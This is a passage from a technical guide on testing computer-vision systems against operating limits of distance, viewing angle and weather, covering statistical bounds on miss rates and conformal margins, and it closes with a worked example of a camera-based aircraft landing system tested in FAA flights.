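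A lens with a narrower field of view can put enough pixels on a distant face, but no lens can remove the turbulent air in between or show the front of a face to a camera high above it. In BRIAR, a face counts as visible if the head is at least 20 pixels tall. The example camera meets this threshold at about 19 metres for a head 23 cm tall, and the same sensor could meet it at 1,000 metres with a lens that has a 1.3-degree field of view.

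For this reason, the programme's systems also use body shape and gait. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) tested one such system, FarSight, on video taken from long distances or elevated positions. The table gives the share of genuine matches FarSight accepted when it wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors, and the share of enrolled people it failed to identify when 1% of searches for people who were not enrolled produced a false match.

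| Video and method | Genuine matches accepted | Enrolled people missed in a search |
|---|---|---|
| Face visible, face only | 66.4% | 57.1% |
| Face visible, all three cues | 83.1% | 44.9% |
| Face hidden or unusable, face only | 30.7% | 82.5% |
| Face hidden or unusable, all three cues | 65.0% | 69.3% |

NIST, the US standards agency, ran an evaluation in 2025 with a different set of enrolled images. FarSight missed 32% of people at the same false-match rate, while the other three systems missed 53% to 66%. Repairing the blur from turbulence contributed little, raising the share of accepted matches from 62.9% to 64.1% in a separate test on visible faces.

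These results are large improvements on earlier systems, but they don't establish operating limits. The difficult test set pools video from "long distances or elevated angles", so a 32% miss rate could combine good results at 300 metres from the ground with very poor ones at 300 metres from a drone. *From Data to Insights* uses a linear model to analyse how such conditions affect scores in the BRIAR data. A linear model just adds the loss from distance to the loss from angle, unless it includes a term for their combination.

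### Passing on each axis and failing in the corner

That assumption fails even in the pixel formula. Suppose a tester wants to approve distances up to 60 metres and angles from side-on to overhead, and 30 pixels are enough for the detector. The tester first increases the distance with the camera level, then returns to 25 metres and raises the camera. These are the pixels on the person's longest visible dimension:

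| Distance | Side | 45° | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 113 | 80 | 33 |
| 40 m | 71 | 50 | 21 |
| 60 m | 47 | 33 | 14 |

The drone passes every test, but the tests cover only the top row and the "Side" column of the table. It fails at 40 and 60 metres when it is directly above the person. The written limits ("up to 60 metres, any angle") cover the whole table, although the tests support only that one row and column.

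Drone images show the same thing with trained networks. The dataset in *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) covers three altitudes and two camera angles, and its test of 22 detectors reports each combination separately. One of them, Rotated ATSS, had these average precision scores, in percent:

| Camera direction | 30 m up | 60 m up | 100 m up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight down | 40.2 | 48.4 | 49.0 |
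| 30° below the horizontal | 40.2 | 40.4 | 34.7 |

When the camera is at 30 metres and pointing straight down, tilting it makes no difference to the score, and climbing to 100 metres raises the score by 9 points. Doing both lowers the score by more than 5 points. If the required score were 40%, either change alone would pass, but the two together would fail.

Distance explains only part of this. A camera 100 metres up and tilted to 30 degrees is 200 metres from the ground at the centre of its view. But all 22 detectors did worse with the tilted camera at 30 metres than with the vertical one at 60 metres, even though both are 60 metres from the ground at the centre. The images for each combination of height and angle show different scenes, however, so part of the difference may come from what was in them.

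Testing a system only at the longest distance and steepest angle is not enough to approve it for everything within those limits, because performance can improve under conditions expected to be harder. In the drone data, 14 of the 22 detectors scored higher at 100 metres than at 30 when looking straight down. *TDBench* (2025), which tests vision-language models on simulated scenes viewed from heights of 5 to 150 metres, finds that accuracy generally falls with height but that large objects can be harder to detect from very low down, probably because the frame cuts them off.

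A system can also enforce these limits together during operation. When the drone in *Alt-UAV* spots a possible target, it plans a position that is close enough, keeps the target inside the front camera's view and has a clear line of sight. With a distance limit of 15 metres and a 60-degree vertical field of view, for example, the drone could be at most 7.5 metres above the target. On 476 simulated flights, adding this step to a system that already screened possible targets raised the success rate from 51.5% to 55.0%.

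### Ways to find the bad corners

The most direct method is a grid that tests every combination of chosen values. *MOO* (2026), a dataset of computer-generated cattle, pairs each of 8 camera heights with each of 16 directions around the animal, so the effects of height and direction can be measured separately. The drawback is the number of images needed. Ten distances, 8 heights and 16 directions make 1,280 combinations, and adding three light levels and three kinds of weather makes 11,520, each of which needs enough images for a reliable result. A grid can also miss a failure that occurs only between the tested values. The drone dataset has only two camera angles because its makers judged that views in between look much like one or the other, but the results at those two angles can't confirm this.

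Boundary search concentrates the tests near the limit. At a fixed angle, the tester finds one distance at which the system passes and one at which it fails, tests halfway between them, and keeps halving the interval. Seven steps reduce a 100-metre interval to less than one metre. Repeating this at ten angles traces the edge of the region with about 70 test conditions, compared with 1,000 for a one-metre grid.

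The method assumes a single boundary at each angle, so it can miss a gap like the one in the earlier invented example, where the detector passed up to 40 metres, failed from 40 to 60, and passed again up to 100. Starting from a pass at 10 metres and a failure at 115, the search would test about 63, 89 and 102 metres and settle near 100 without testing any distance in the gap. Testing a coarse grid of distances first reduces the risk of missing such a gap.

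A search can look for failures directly instead of tracing a boundary. Alcorn's team tried to make the classifier give particular wrong answers. Random sampling at promising distances succeeded in 78% of trials, and following small changes in pose that made the wrong answer more likely succeeded in 92%. A successful search proves that a failure exists, which is enough to reject a claimed envelope. But the search selects bad cases on purpose, so its results can't be used to estimate recall, and finding no failures doesn't prove that a region is safe.

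All three methods need images from many exact positions, which makes simulation attractive, but viewpoint is harder to simulate than most conditions. NRTK offers functions that add blur, noise or haze to an existing photograph, but lists none that change the viewing angle. *Enabling Robust, Real-Time Verification of Vision-Based Navigation through View Synthesis* (Neuhalfen, Grzymisch and Sánchez-Gestido, 2025) explains why, using images of spacecraft. Rotating the camera about its own line of sight only rotates the picture. Moving around the object changes the picture in a way that depends on the distance to every point, and it reveals surfaces that the original image doesn't contain. Synthetic views made from existing photographs are therefore least reliable at viewpoints far from any real photograph, where testers need them most.

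A full 3D model avoids that problem but may not look real. Alcorn's team kept only the best 30 of about 100 purchased models and checked that the classifier recognized them from ordinary angles. They also found real photographs on the Internet that the classifier had misclassified, and reproduced the objects' poses with their 3D models. For setting an envelope, simulation is safest when used to choose where to test. Neuhalfen and colleagues propose a measure of how different two camera poses are, which can identify poorly covered regions before anyone takes the pictures. Real images from those regions, and from regions where the system fails in simulation, can then show whether the limit holds.

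## Turning test results into a bound

Once testers have real images from the region they care about, they need to know how many are enough. A detector that finds 20 out of 20 pedestrians has an observed recall of 100%, but a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten would get the same score 12% of the time. The performance floor is therefore lower than the observed score, by an amount that depends mainly on the number of independent trials.

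### Tests without a miss

Suppose a detector's true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances in the next. The probability of n trials without a miss is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With any higher miss rate, a clean result would be even less likely.

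| Trials without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Recall floor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 95% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 99% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 99.9% |

The last row comes from *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the formula to limit false alerts from software that screens for AI-written text. The bound is about 3 ÷ n, so demonstrating a miss rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

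The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. A detector with a miss rate of 5% or more would pass the 59-trial test less than 5% of the time. The miss rate itself is a fixed number that is either below 5% or not. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by the European aviation regulator EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, that people commonly misread a confidence level as the probability that the true value lies within the stated limits.

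The bound covers one frozen version of the network, at one decision threshold, for pedestrians from the same population as those in the test and under the conditions tested. It no longer applies if engineers retrain the network or change the threshold. Because it limits a long-run rate, engineers can't use it to predict whether the detector will find a particular person or how many of the next hundred it will miss.

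### When the detector misses some

A test that allows no misses will often fail good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% meets a 5% requirement, but has only a 30% chance of completing 59 trials without a miss.

The exact binomial bound, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, allows for misses. If the detector misses x out of n people, the upper bound U is the miss rate at which x or fewer misses would happen 5% of the time:

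Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) × U^k × (1 − U)^(n − k) = 0.05

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. U is the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x (*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, 2026), so most statistical software can compute it in one line. With no misses, the equation reduces to the earlier rule. One miss in 59 trials raises the bound from 4.95% to 7.8%.

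| Misses | Trials needed for "below 5%" | Trials needed for "below 1%" | Chance that a detector with a 2% miss rate passes the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 76% |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 | 92% |

Every row gives the same protection against a bad detector. The longer tests are fairer to a good one.

Testers have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan 59 trials, see one miss, and carry on to 93 in the hope of passing under the second row. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% would pass this two-stage test about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential methods let testers decide whether to stop or continue based on the results, but the bounds above do not.

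### The cost of detail

An operating envelope needs a separate floor for each combination of test conditions. Five distances, four viewing angles and four lighting conditions make 80 combinations, or cells. At 59 trials per cell, that comes to 4,720 trials.

Those trials support each cell's floor separately, but not all 80 floors together. If the true miss rate were 5% in every cell, each cell would have nearly a 5% chance of a clean result, and there would be a 98% chance that at least one passed by luck.

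The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted 5% risk among the claims. Each of the 80 cells gets 0.0625%, which raises the requirement from 59 clean trials per cell to 144, or 11,520 in total. It works whether or not the cells' results are related.

The number of trials needed per claim grows slowly with the number of claims. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of when to accept an image classifier's answer, applies the same correction to 315 candidate rules. Showing that a rule's error rate is below 5% then takes 171 accepted examples without an error, not many more than the 144 needed for 80 claims. An 80-cell envelope requires many trials in total because each cell needs its own, whereas the 315 rules share one set of examples. An engineer who tries many decision thresholds on the same test images and keeps the best one should likewise correct for the number tried.

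A test with no misses in any of the 80 cells is also unlikely. A detector that misses 1% of people in every cell would complete 144 trials without a miss in only about 19 of the 80 cells. The engineer therefore has to allow some misses, which requires still more trials.

Some cells may be impossible to fill. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a report by Daedalean for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) divided the possible positions of a landing aircraft into 1,000 cells and had images from about 700. The empty cells were mostly positions that are dangerous to fly in. Some of the 700 may also lack a useful floor, because a cell counted as covered if it had at least one image.

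### Two ways to save trials

Engineers can reduce the cost by making assumptions about how the cells are related.

| Test plan | Trials | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 59 in each of 80 cells | 4,720 | Each cell's floor, taken separately |
| 144 in each of 80 cells | 11,520 | All 80 floors together |
| 113 in each of the 16 cells at the longest distance | 1,808 | All 80 floors together, if recall never rises with distance |
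| 59 drawn at random from all cells | 59 | Average recall across all cells |

Pooling, in the last row, can hide a complete failure. Suppose a detector misses everyone in one cell, such as people seen from overhead at 100 metres in the dark, and nobody in the other 79. Its average miss rate is 1.25%, so the claim of "below 5%" is true, and the pooled test would show no misses 48% of the time. If the drone then flies mostly at night, the mix of conditions changes and the average no longer applies. Cima and colleagues therefore require test images and operational images to be independent draws from the same operating space. They also want engineers to check subsets of that space for weak performance that an average would hide.

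The third row assumes that performance falls steadily with distance, so a pass at the longest distance covers all the shorter ones. This cuts the number of trials in the joint plan by 84%. But the assumption failed for the camera-and-radar system described earlier, which had its lowest recall at the shortest distances. A compromise is to add 20 trials in each of the 64 nearer cells, for a total of 3,088. Twenty clean trials in a cell would rule out a miss rate above 14%, which is enough to catch a large dip but not a small one.

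### Why video frames are not separate trials

Filming one pedestrian for two seconds at 30 frames per second produces 60 frames, one more than the zero-miss rule requires. If the detector finds the pedestrian in every frame, that is good evidence that it can detect that person in the same clothing and lighting, but very little evidence that it can detect other people.

Errors in successive frames are not always related. Cima and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, the error comes from a quirk of one image and would disappear if a single pixel changed, so the next frame is nearly an independent trial. In the second, the error occurs because the scene is hard or the training data contained few similar scenes, and it tends to persist for as long as the scene does.

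Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long errors persisted in their landing system. Its network describes the runway's outline in each image with six numbers, such as the position of the vanishing point where the runway's edges would meet. For each approach to a runway, they calculated the correlation between errors one frame apart, two frames apart and so on, and added the correlations up:

τ = 1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

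Here ρ₁ is the correlation between errors one frame apart, and τ, the integrated autocorrelation time, is roughly the number of frames that carry as much information as one independent measurement. For the five numbers listed, τ was between 2.72 and 3.52 seconds, or 16 to 21 frames at the system's rate of six frames per second.

These figures probably understate the problem for new runways, because they come from approaches in the training set. The calculation also subtracts each approach's average error, so an error that stays constant for a whole approach doesn't count towards τ. In one example from a runway outside the training set, τ was 6.0 seconds for the runway's inclination in the image but only 0.6 seconds for another of the six numbers.

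Correlation matters even more when a calculation depends on several misses in a row. The landing system stops tracking a runway after a set number of consecutive misses. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that, with a 10% miss rate per frame, the chance of losing track within five minutes is 1.6% if the limit is five misses and 1.6 in ten million if it is ten. For simplicity, they assume that misses are independent between frames, and they say that a complete assessment would include correlations.

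Leaving them out can have an enormous effect. Suppose the overall miss rate is still 10%, but each miss is followed by another half the time. The chance of ten misses in a row within five minutes is then about 16%. In this example τ is less than half a second, much shorter than the values for the runway's outline, though those come from a different network in the same system.

The safest remedy is to count encounters instead of frames. Each pedestrian, or each approach to a runway, is then one trial with one result, such as "found in time to stop". The resulting floor also applies to encounters, which is usually what the task requires.

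### A guarantee on average error

For a system that measures something, such as an aircraft's position, the size of its errors matters as well as the number of misses. The FAA report shows how to bound the average error on new images. The report's term for this bound is "generalization guarantee".

They divide each error by the uncertainty that the network predicts for that image, and assume that the results are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With n independent test images, the true average lies within this distance of the observed one, except with probability δ:

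√2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) ÷ √n

The inverse error function, erf⁻¹, comes from the normal distribution and is about 4 for the tiny δ used here. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that σ is below 5 and that n is one million. They divide a total allowed risk of one in ten million among twelve statements, as in the Bonferroni correction. The resulting margin is 0.029. For the vanishing point's horizontal position, the observed average error was 0.284 predicted standard deviations, so the guarantee places the true average between 0.255 and 0.313.

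The million test images were hypothetical. The calculation assumes, "optimistically" in the report's word, that they would give the same results as the smaller validation set, which engineers use during development to compare versions of a network. Collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight at six frames per second, and 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label them.

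The guarantee also depends on the images being independent. If 16 to 21 frames are equivalent to one independent image, a million frames are equivalent to only 47,000 to 61,000, and the margin grows from 0.029 to between 0.12 and 0.13. Recording the million frames at 30 frames per second would cut the flying time to nine hours. But if errors persist for about three seconds at any frame rate, those frames would be equivalent to only about 9,500 to 12,300 independent images.

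A confidence level of 99.99999% accounts only for random variation in sampling. The chance that an assumption is wrong is far larger than one in ten million. The validation results left out one runway because its errors were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data, so the guarantee does not cover runways like it. The errors also departed from a normal distribution mainly at the extremes, where a landing system's dangerous errors would be. A more recent FAA report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), explicitly states the premises and assumptions of its safety argument, which makes them easier for a reviewer to dispute.

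The 2021 report also simulates whole approaches. It draws a new random error for every frame and passes the results through a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines each measurement with a prediction of the aircraft's motion. In 20 simulated runs of each of two approaches, the filter removed the large outliers. However, a Kalman filter assumes that measurement errors are white noise of known variance, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) points out. White noise is uncorrelated from one measurement to the next, so it largely averages out. An error that lasts three seconds does not average out this way, so the simulation probably makes the filtered position look more accurate than it would be in flight.

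### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a margin for error without assuming a normal distribution. The tester measures k errors on calibration data and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a target failure rate α, the margin is the error with this rank, rounded up to a whole number:

rank = (k + 1) × (1 − α)

With 99 calibration errors and an α of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. The next error will be within it at least 90% of the time if the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks.

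With only eight calibration errors, the formula sets the margin at the ninth smallest, which doesn't exist, so no finite margin is valid. A 90% margin needs at least nine errors, and a 95% margin needs at least 19.

This guarantee needs only 19 errors, far fewer than the 59 trials behind a 95% floor, because it is weaker. It holds on average over possible calibration sets. If many teams each collected 19 errors and used the largest as their margin, the next error would fall within the margin 95% of the time, averaged across the teams. But 38% of the teams would have a margin that covers less than 95% of future errors. With 59 errors each, only 5% of the teams would.

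*KEPT* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses the method to keep robots and drones away from walls in tunnels filled with smoke or fog. The vehicle's lidar map estimates the distance from each small cell of space to the nearest surface. The dangerous error is an overestimate, because the wall is then closer than it appears. The vehicle therefore stays out of a region called the keepout, which contains every cell whose estimated distance is at most the vehicle's radius plus the conformal margin.

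Fog makes the errors larger, so a single margin would be too small in thick fog and needlessly large in clear air. The system therefore sorts views into four classes by the share of expected lidar returns that arrive, and calibrates a margin for each class. If a class has too few calibration cells, its margin becomes infinite. To avoid this, Kim and Kim merge very small classes with a neighbouring class before calibration.

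On held-out parts of recordings from a smoke-filled building, the class margins covered 90.0% of the errors in unsafe cells, which was the target. A single margin covered 87.3% in the foggiest class and 91.3% in the clearest. The shortfall in the foggiest class could be chance, since the 95% interval for that class runs from 82.6% to 91.5%. The class margins placed 91.8% of unsafe cells inside the keepout, compared with 56.5% for a fixed buffer of 0.3 metres. But they also made the keepout nearly three times as large as the fixed buffer did, which can close off a narrow passage.

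The 90% coverage applies to a single map cell, not to a whole flight. A flight with 100 position checks would need a failure rate of 0.1% at each check to keep the total risk within 10%. That would require at least 999 calibration cells in every class. The planner also causes a problem with exchangeability that more data won't fix. It sends the vehicle where the map shows free space, which favours places where the map overestimates the distance to the wall. Kim and Kim acknowledge that the calibration does not establish coverage for cells chosen this way.

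*SCORE* (Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a companion system by the same researchers. Its guarantee covers only the observed band, meaning space that is in range, within the field of view and not hidden behind something else. The system combines lidar with a thermal camera and abstains on any cell where neither sensor gets a return. In simulated clear air, it could certify 44% of the space near obstacles with the better sensor alone and 62% with both. In fog with 8 metres of visibility, those figures fell to 27% and 37%. A planner that treated the remaining 63% as free would have no guarantee there.

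Tests on real lidar data from bad weather show how uneven coverage can be. The target was again 90%:

| Weather | One margin for all conditions | Margin adjusted to measured visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Light fog | 78.0% | 82.5% |
| Dense fog | 76.2% | 92.6% |
| Snow | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| Rain | 89.6% | 83.1% |

Adjusting the margin restored coverage in dense fog but increased the average margin from 2.4 to 3.2 metres. Coverage was still well below 90% in light fog, and it got worse in rain. Evidently, two scenes with similar lidar returns can have different errors, and the visibility measure can't distinguish them.

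### Setting a limit in one place and using it in another

All these bounds require new data to resemble the test data. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested what happens when the data come from somewhere else. They trained detectors to find people in aerial photographs from mountain searches, set each decision threshold at one location to produce a chosen number of false alarms per image, and then applied it unchanged at new locations. Altogether they tested 15 locations, with these results:

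| Detector | False alarms per image, target 0.5 | False alarms per image, target 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n | 0.87 | 1.68 |
| YOLO11n, earlier run | 1.70 | 3.08 |
| Small detector for a drone's own computer | 2.24 | 3.61 |

YOLO11n, a standard detector, exceeded its target by a factor of 1.7 in one run and 3.1 to 3.4 in the other. The small detector exceeded it by a factor of 3.6 to 4.5. The two YOLO11n runs differed by nearly a factor of two despite using the same training recipe, so an operator can't correct for the excess by dividing by a known factor.

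Re-scoring each detector's 16 best candidates with a larger model on the ground kept the overshoot to a factor of 1.6 or less. For YOLO11n, however, the reduction in false alarms varied too much between locations to rule out chance.

A single calibration location can support a limit with only 50% confidence, however many photographs it supplies. This follows from the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. If the calibration location and the next one are exchangeable, the next is as likely to have more false alarms as fewer.

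Recall is just as uncertain. YOLO11n found 45.1% of 3,091 people at the 0.5 target. If the people were independent trials, the 95% interval would be about 43% to 47%. Venkat and Anjali instead calculated the interval by repeatedly redrawing whole locations at random, and got 38% to 61%. A sample of about 70 independent people would be expected to give an interval that wide.

Overlap between training and test images can hide the problem. In the version of the mountain dataset that Venkat and Anjali used, 66 of the 103 published test images were exact copies of training images. They removed the copies. In a second dataset, of thermal images, all 39 apparent recordings had frames in both the training and test sets. The small detector found 32.7% of people with that published split, but only 12.3%, with somewhat more false alarms, when they kept whole recordings out of training. They describe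 this comparison as exploratory because they had chosen the detector's first-stage settings using images from some of the held-out recordings. The two splits also differ in other ways, so overlap may not account for the whole drop.

When a limit has to hold in new places, the number of places tested matters more than the number of images. If a detector had stayed within its false-alarm target at all 15 mountain locations, it could still have failed at up to 18% of similar locations under the zero-miss rule. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 locations without a failure, chosen at random from the kind of terrain where the drone will fly.

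## A worked envelope: landing an aircraft by camera

Balduzzi and colleagues studied a landing system that Daedalean built for small private aircraft. The system has written limits on distance, angle, weather and light, which can be compared with results from two flights. FAA staff watched it fly in Florida in March 2021. It failed several times, but Balduzzi and colleagues don't attribute any of the failures on approach to distance or viewing angle.

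### From image to position

The Visual Landing System works in six steps:

1. A forward-facing camera takes six 12.3-megapixel images a second.
2. A neural network, the detector, draws a box around each runway it finds. Ordinary tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame.
3. Once the pilot or a flight plan has selected a runway, the software cuts out a region three times the size of its box and resizes it to 128 × 128 pixels.
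4. Four copies of another network, the extractor, each estimate the six numbers that describe the runway's outline, with an uncertainty. The copies differ only in their random starting values. The system averages their estimates and counts any disagreement between them as extra uncertainty.
5. A formula converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation.
6. A Kalman filter smooths the results from successive images.

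Step 5 also needs the runway's real width, because a narrow runway nearby can look the same in a single image as a wide one farther off. The system takes the width from a database. If the database gives 33 metres for a runway that is 30 metres wide, the estimated distance and height are both 10% too large, but the angle of approach is still correct.

Because of the resizing in step 3, the runway fills roughly the same share of the extractor's input at any distance, but a distant runway is blurrier. The pilot can easily check the estimated position because the display draws the estimated outline over the camera image. If the outline fits and the runway width is right, the position is also right.

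### The limits

Distances are measured from the runway threshold, the end nearest the aircraft. The last column is partly an inference. Balduzzi and colleagues say the ranges reflect typical private flying, and they list visibility and sun height among the conditions for adequate contrast.

| Condition | Limit | Set mainly by |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest distance | 2 nautical miles (3,704 m) | the image |
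| Nearest distance | 0.3 nautical miles (556 m) | both |
| Glide slope (angle of descent path) | 2.5° to 8° | the operation |
| Lateral deviation from the centre line | under 5° | the operation |
| Azimuth (camera direction relative to the runway) | under 30° | the operation |
| Pitch | under 20° | the operation |
| Roll | under 30° | the operation |
| Height above ground | 100 to 2,300 feet | the operation |
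| Visibility | over 4 km | the image |
| Sun above the horizon | more than 5° | the image |
| Runway | hard surface, clear markings, fully in view | the image |

Over level ground, the limits on path angle and distance make the 2,300-foot ceiling redundant, because an aircraft on an 8-degree path is only about 1,730 feet up at 2 nautical miles. The 100-foot minimum still applies, because an aircraft on a 2.5-degree path is down to 86 feet at 0.3 nautical miles.

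Other limits are less strict together than they look. A visibility of 4 km is just enough to see the threshold from 3.7 km, but the far end of a 1,200-metre runway is then 4.9 km away and may be hidden by haze.

The angles also depend on where they are measured from. The 5-degree lateral limit is measured from a point 2 km beyond the threshold, so an aircraft 556 metres short of the runway can be up to 224 metres to one side of the centre line and still be within the limit. That position is 22 degrees off the centre line when measured from the threshold.

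### Why there is a near limit

Daedalean didn't intend the documented system to guide the last part of the approach or the touchdown. In the autonomous version, an extension or another system would take over at 0.3 nautical miles.

Balduzzi and colleagues found that the extractor's worst errors were on wrongly labelled images and on runways that were very far away or very close. They attribute the close-range errors to how quickly the picture changes and to a probable shortage of training images from the last second before the threshold. At 40 metres per second, an aircraft moves 6.7 metres between frames, so the threshold's width in the image grows by about 1% per frame at 556 metres but by 15% at 50 metres. Only six of the 540 frames in a 90-second approach come from the last second.

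### What a one-pixel error costs

The far limit has a geometric basis, which the example camera (1,920 pixels across 60 degrees) can illustrate. Suppose the runway is 30 metres wide and the aircraft is level and on the centre line. The width of the threshold in pixels gives the distance, by the pixel formula. How far the threshold appears below the horizon also gives the distance, if the height is known. The height comes from the angle at which the runway's two edges converge in the image:

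height = runway width ÷ (2 × tan(half the angle between the edges))

The table shows the approximate effect of small errors in each measurement.

| Position | Height | Distance error per pixel of width | Distance error per pixel below the horizon | Height error per degree between the edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles, 2.5° | 164 m | 275 m | 50 m | 16 m |
| 2 nautical miles, 8° | 527 m | 275 m | 16 m | 160 m |
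| 0.3 nautical miles, 2.5° | 26 m | 6 m | 7 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.3 nautical miles, 8° | 85 m | 6 m | 2 m | 4 m |

The far limit is 6.7 times the near one, but the same error in width costs 44 times as much there, because the error in distance grows with the square of the distance. (The aircraft's camera had about twice as many pixels across, so with a similar field of view its errors would be about half as large.)

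At low viewing angles the runway looks squashed, and each vertical pixel covers a longer stretch of ground. From 2 nautical miles, a one-pixel vertical error shifts the estimated distance by 50 metres on the shallowest permitted path and by 16 metres on the steepest. Height estimates, by contrast, are more sensitive to error from high up, where the runway edges converge at only about 3 degrees, so a one-degree error changes the estimated height by more than 100 metres.

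The real system uses different measurements, but Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar pattern. The system's distance estimate is most sensitive to certain angle errors when the aircraft is low or far to one side, and its height estimate is most sensitive to them when the aircraft is high and far away. Within 1 km of the runway and aligned with it, the distance, height and glide slope estimates are all very robust. The near limit therefore can't be due to the geometry, which improves as the aircraft approaches.

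The analysis covers distances from 500 metres to 3 km and heights of at least 60 metres. It leaves out the outermost 700 metres of the envelope, where pixel errors have the largest effect, and the lowest part, where the distance estimate is most sensitive.

### Two flights in Florida

The flights included ordinary landings, sharp turns, approaches near the angle limits and landings as darkness fell. The table follows the main text of the FAA report.

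| Time and runway | Approaches | Training approaches on this runway | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midday, Sebastian 10 | 4 | 25 | guidance on all, with brief losses of the runway on two |
| Midday, Vero Beach 12L | 4 | none | guidance on two, no track on two |
| Midday, Melbourne 9L | 1 | 4 | guidance on an 8° approach |
| Evening, Vero Beach 12R | 3 | none | guidance on all, despite sun glare |
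| Evening, Sebastian 23 | 7 | 2 | guidance on all, starting later as the light faded |
| Dusk, Melbourne 9L | 1 | 4 | runway not detected |

On the first approach, guidance began about 1.9 nautical miles out, close to the far limit. For most of the descent, the system's glide slope stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS glide slope. The comparison can't show much closer agreement, because Balduzzi and colleagues assume the GPS position is accurate to 10 metres. Measured from the system's reference point 1 km beyond the threshold, a 10-metre error is about 0.1 degrees at the far limit and 0.4 degrees at the near limit.

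The brief losses at Sebastian happened when the pilot made sharp, random turns. The onboard computer could run the detector at most once every 1.4 seconds, and between runs the software estimated where the runway had moved. The envelope limits the aircraft's roll angle but not its turn rate. At 3 degrees per second, the view shifts by 4.2 degrees between detections, or about 120 pixels on the example camera, while a 30-metre runway at 2 nautical miles is only 13 pixels wide.

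On two of the four approaches to Vero Beach 12L, the detector reported several runways, including a parallel one that had come into view first, and the system never established a track on the right one. According to the main text, the system's uncertainty was very high and it gave no guidance. The appendix, which labels the flights and approaches differently, describes two approaches on which the system locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. These may be the same two, since both accounts number them six and eight. If so, the failure was more serious than the main text suggests, because a pilot is less likely to notice wrong guidance than missing guidance.

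Daedalean had switched off the check for unfamiliar images during the flights because it wasn't finished. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the later version easily recognizes the wrong lock. They also plan to show the pilot all detected runways and ask for confirmation, which would help only in aircraft that have a pilot.

Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges that resembled the ends of a runway. On the first evening approach to Vero Beach, it slightly underestimated both distance and height because the runway width in its database was wrong. The angle of approach was still accurate, as expected from the geometry.

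The system's range fell as the evening light faded. Guidance at Sebastian began 1.4 nautical miles out on the first approach and progressively closer in after that, though always more than 1 nautical mile out. Some of these approaches took place during and after sunset, outside the 5-degree sun limit, and the system still gave useful guidance. At the final landing it didn't detect the runway, although the FAA pilots could see it. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than the pilots' view.

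The final landing was well outside the envelope, so its failure doesn't contradict it. The earlier approaches are more informative about how to write an envelope, because the usable range shrank gradually as the light faded. Separate entries for "2 nautical miles" and "sun above 5 degrees" wrongly suggest that the full range is available until the sun reaches the limit. A table of distances for each light level would describe the system better.

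### Familiar and unfamiliar runways

The limits also don't distinguish between runways the network trained on and new ones, although the network performed very differently on the two during development. Balduzzi and colleagues report the extractor's errors for one of the six numbers, the threshold's distance from the vanishing point in the image. The figures come from partway through training, so the final network may have done better.

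| Test images | Median error | 95% of errors below | Errors within the predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames from the training flights | 1.6 px | 18 px | 76% |
| New approaches to three familiar runways | 1.1 to 5.8 px | 13 to 52 px | 28% to 80% |
| Runways left out of training | 17.3 px | 313 px | 27% |

If the network's uncertainty estimates were correct, about 68% of its errors would fall within one predicted standard deviation. On new runways only 27% did, so the network was less accurate and its uncertainty estimates were too small. An approach could meet every limit on distance, angle and weather and still produce errors like these.

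There were too few flights to show how often the system fails to give guidance on unfamiliar runways. It gave guidance on five of seven such approaches, so even if the approaches were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 66% at 95% confidence. All seven were also at the same airport.

### EASA's two domains

EASA distinguishes an aircraft's situation from a network's input in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions under which the whole AI-based system is designed to work. EASA uses operational design domain (ODD) only for the learned component inside that system, a narrower meaning than usual.

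The landing system shows why both are necessary. For the system as a whole, daylight means that the sun is more than 5 degrees above the horizon. For the extractor, the sample requirements in the FAA report express this as an image brightness between 30 and 140, a contrast between 25 and 95, and a sharpness above 4.5. The extractor's domain also includes only crops that contain a runway. If the detector labels a river as a runway, the extractor is outside its domain, even though the aircraft may be within the system's.

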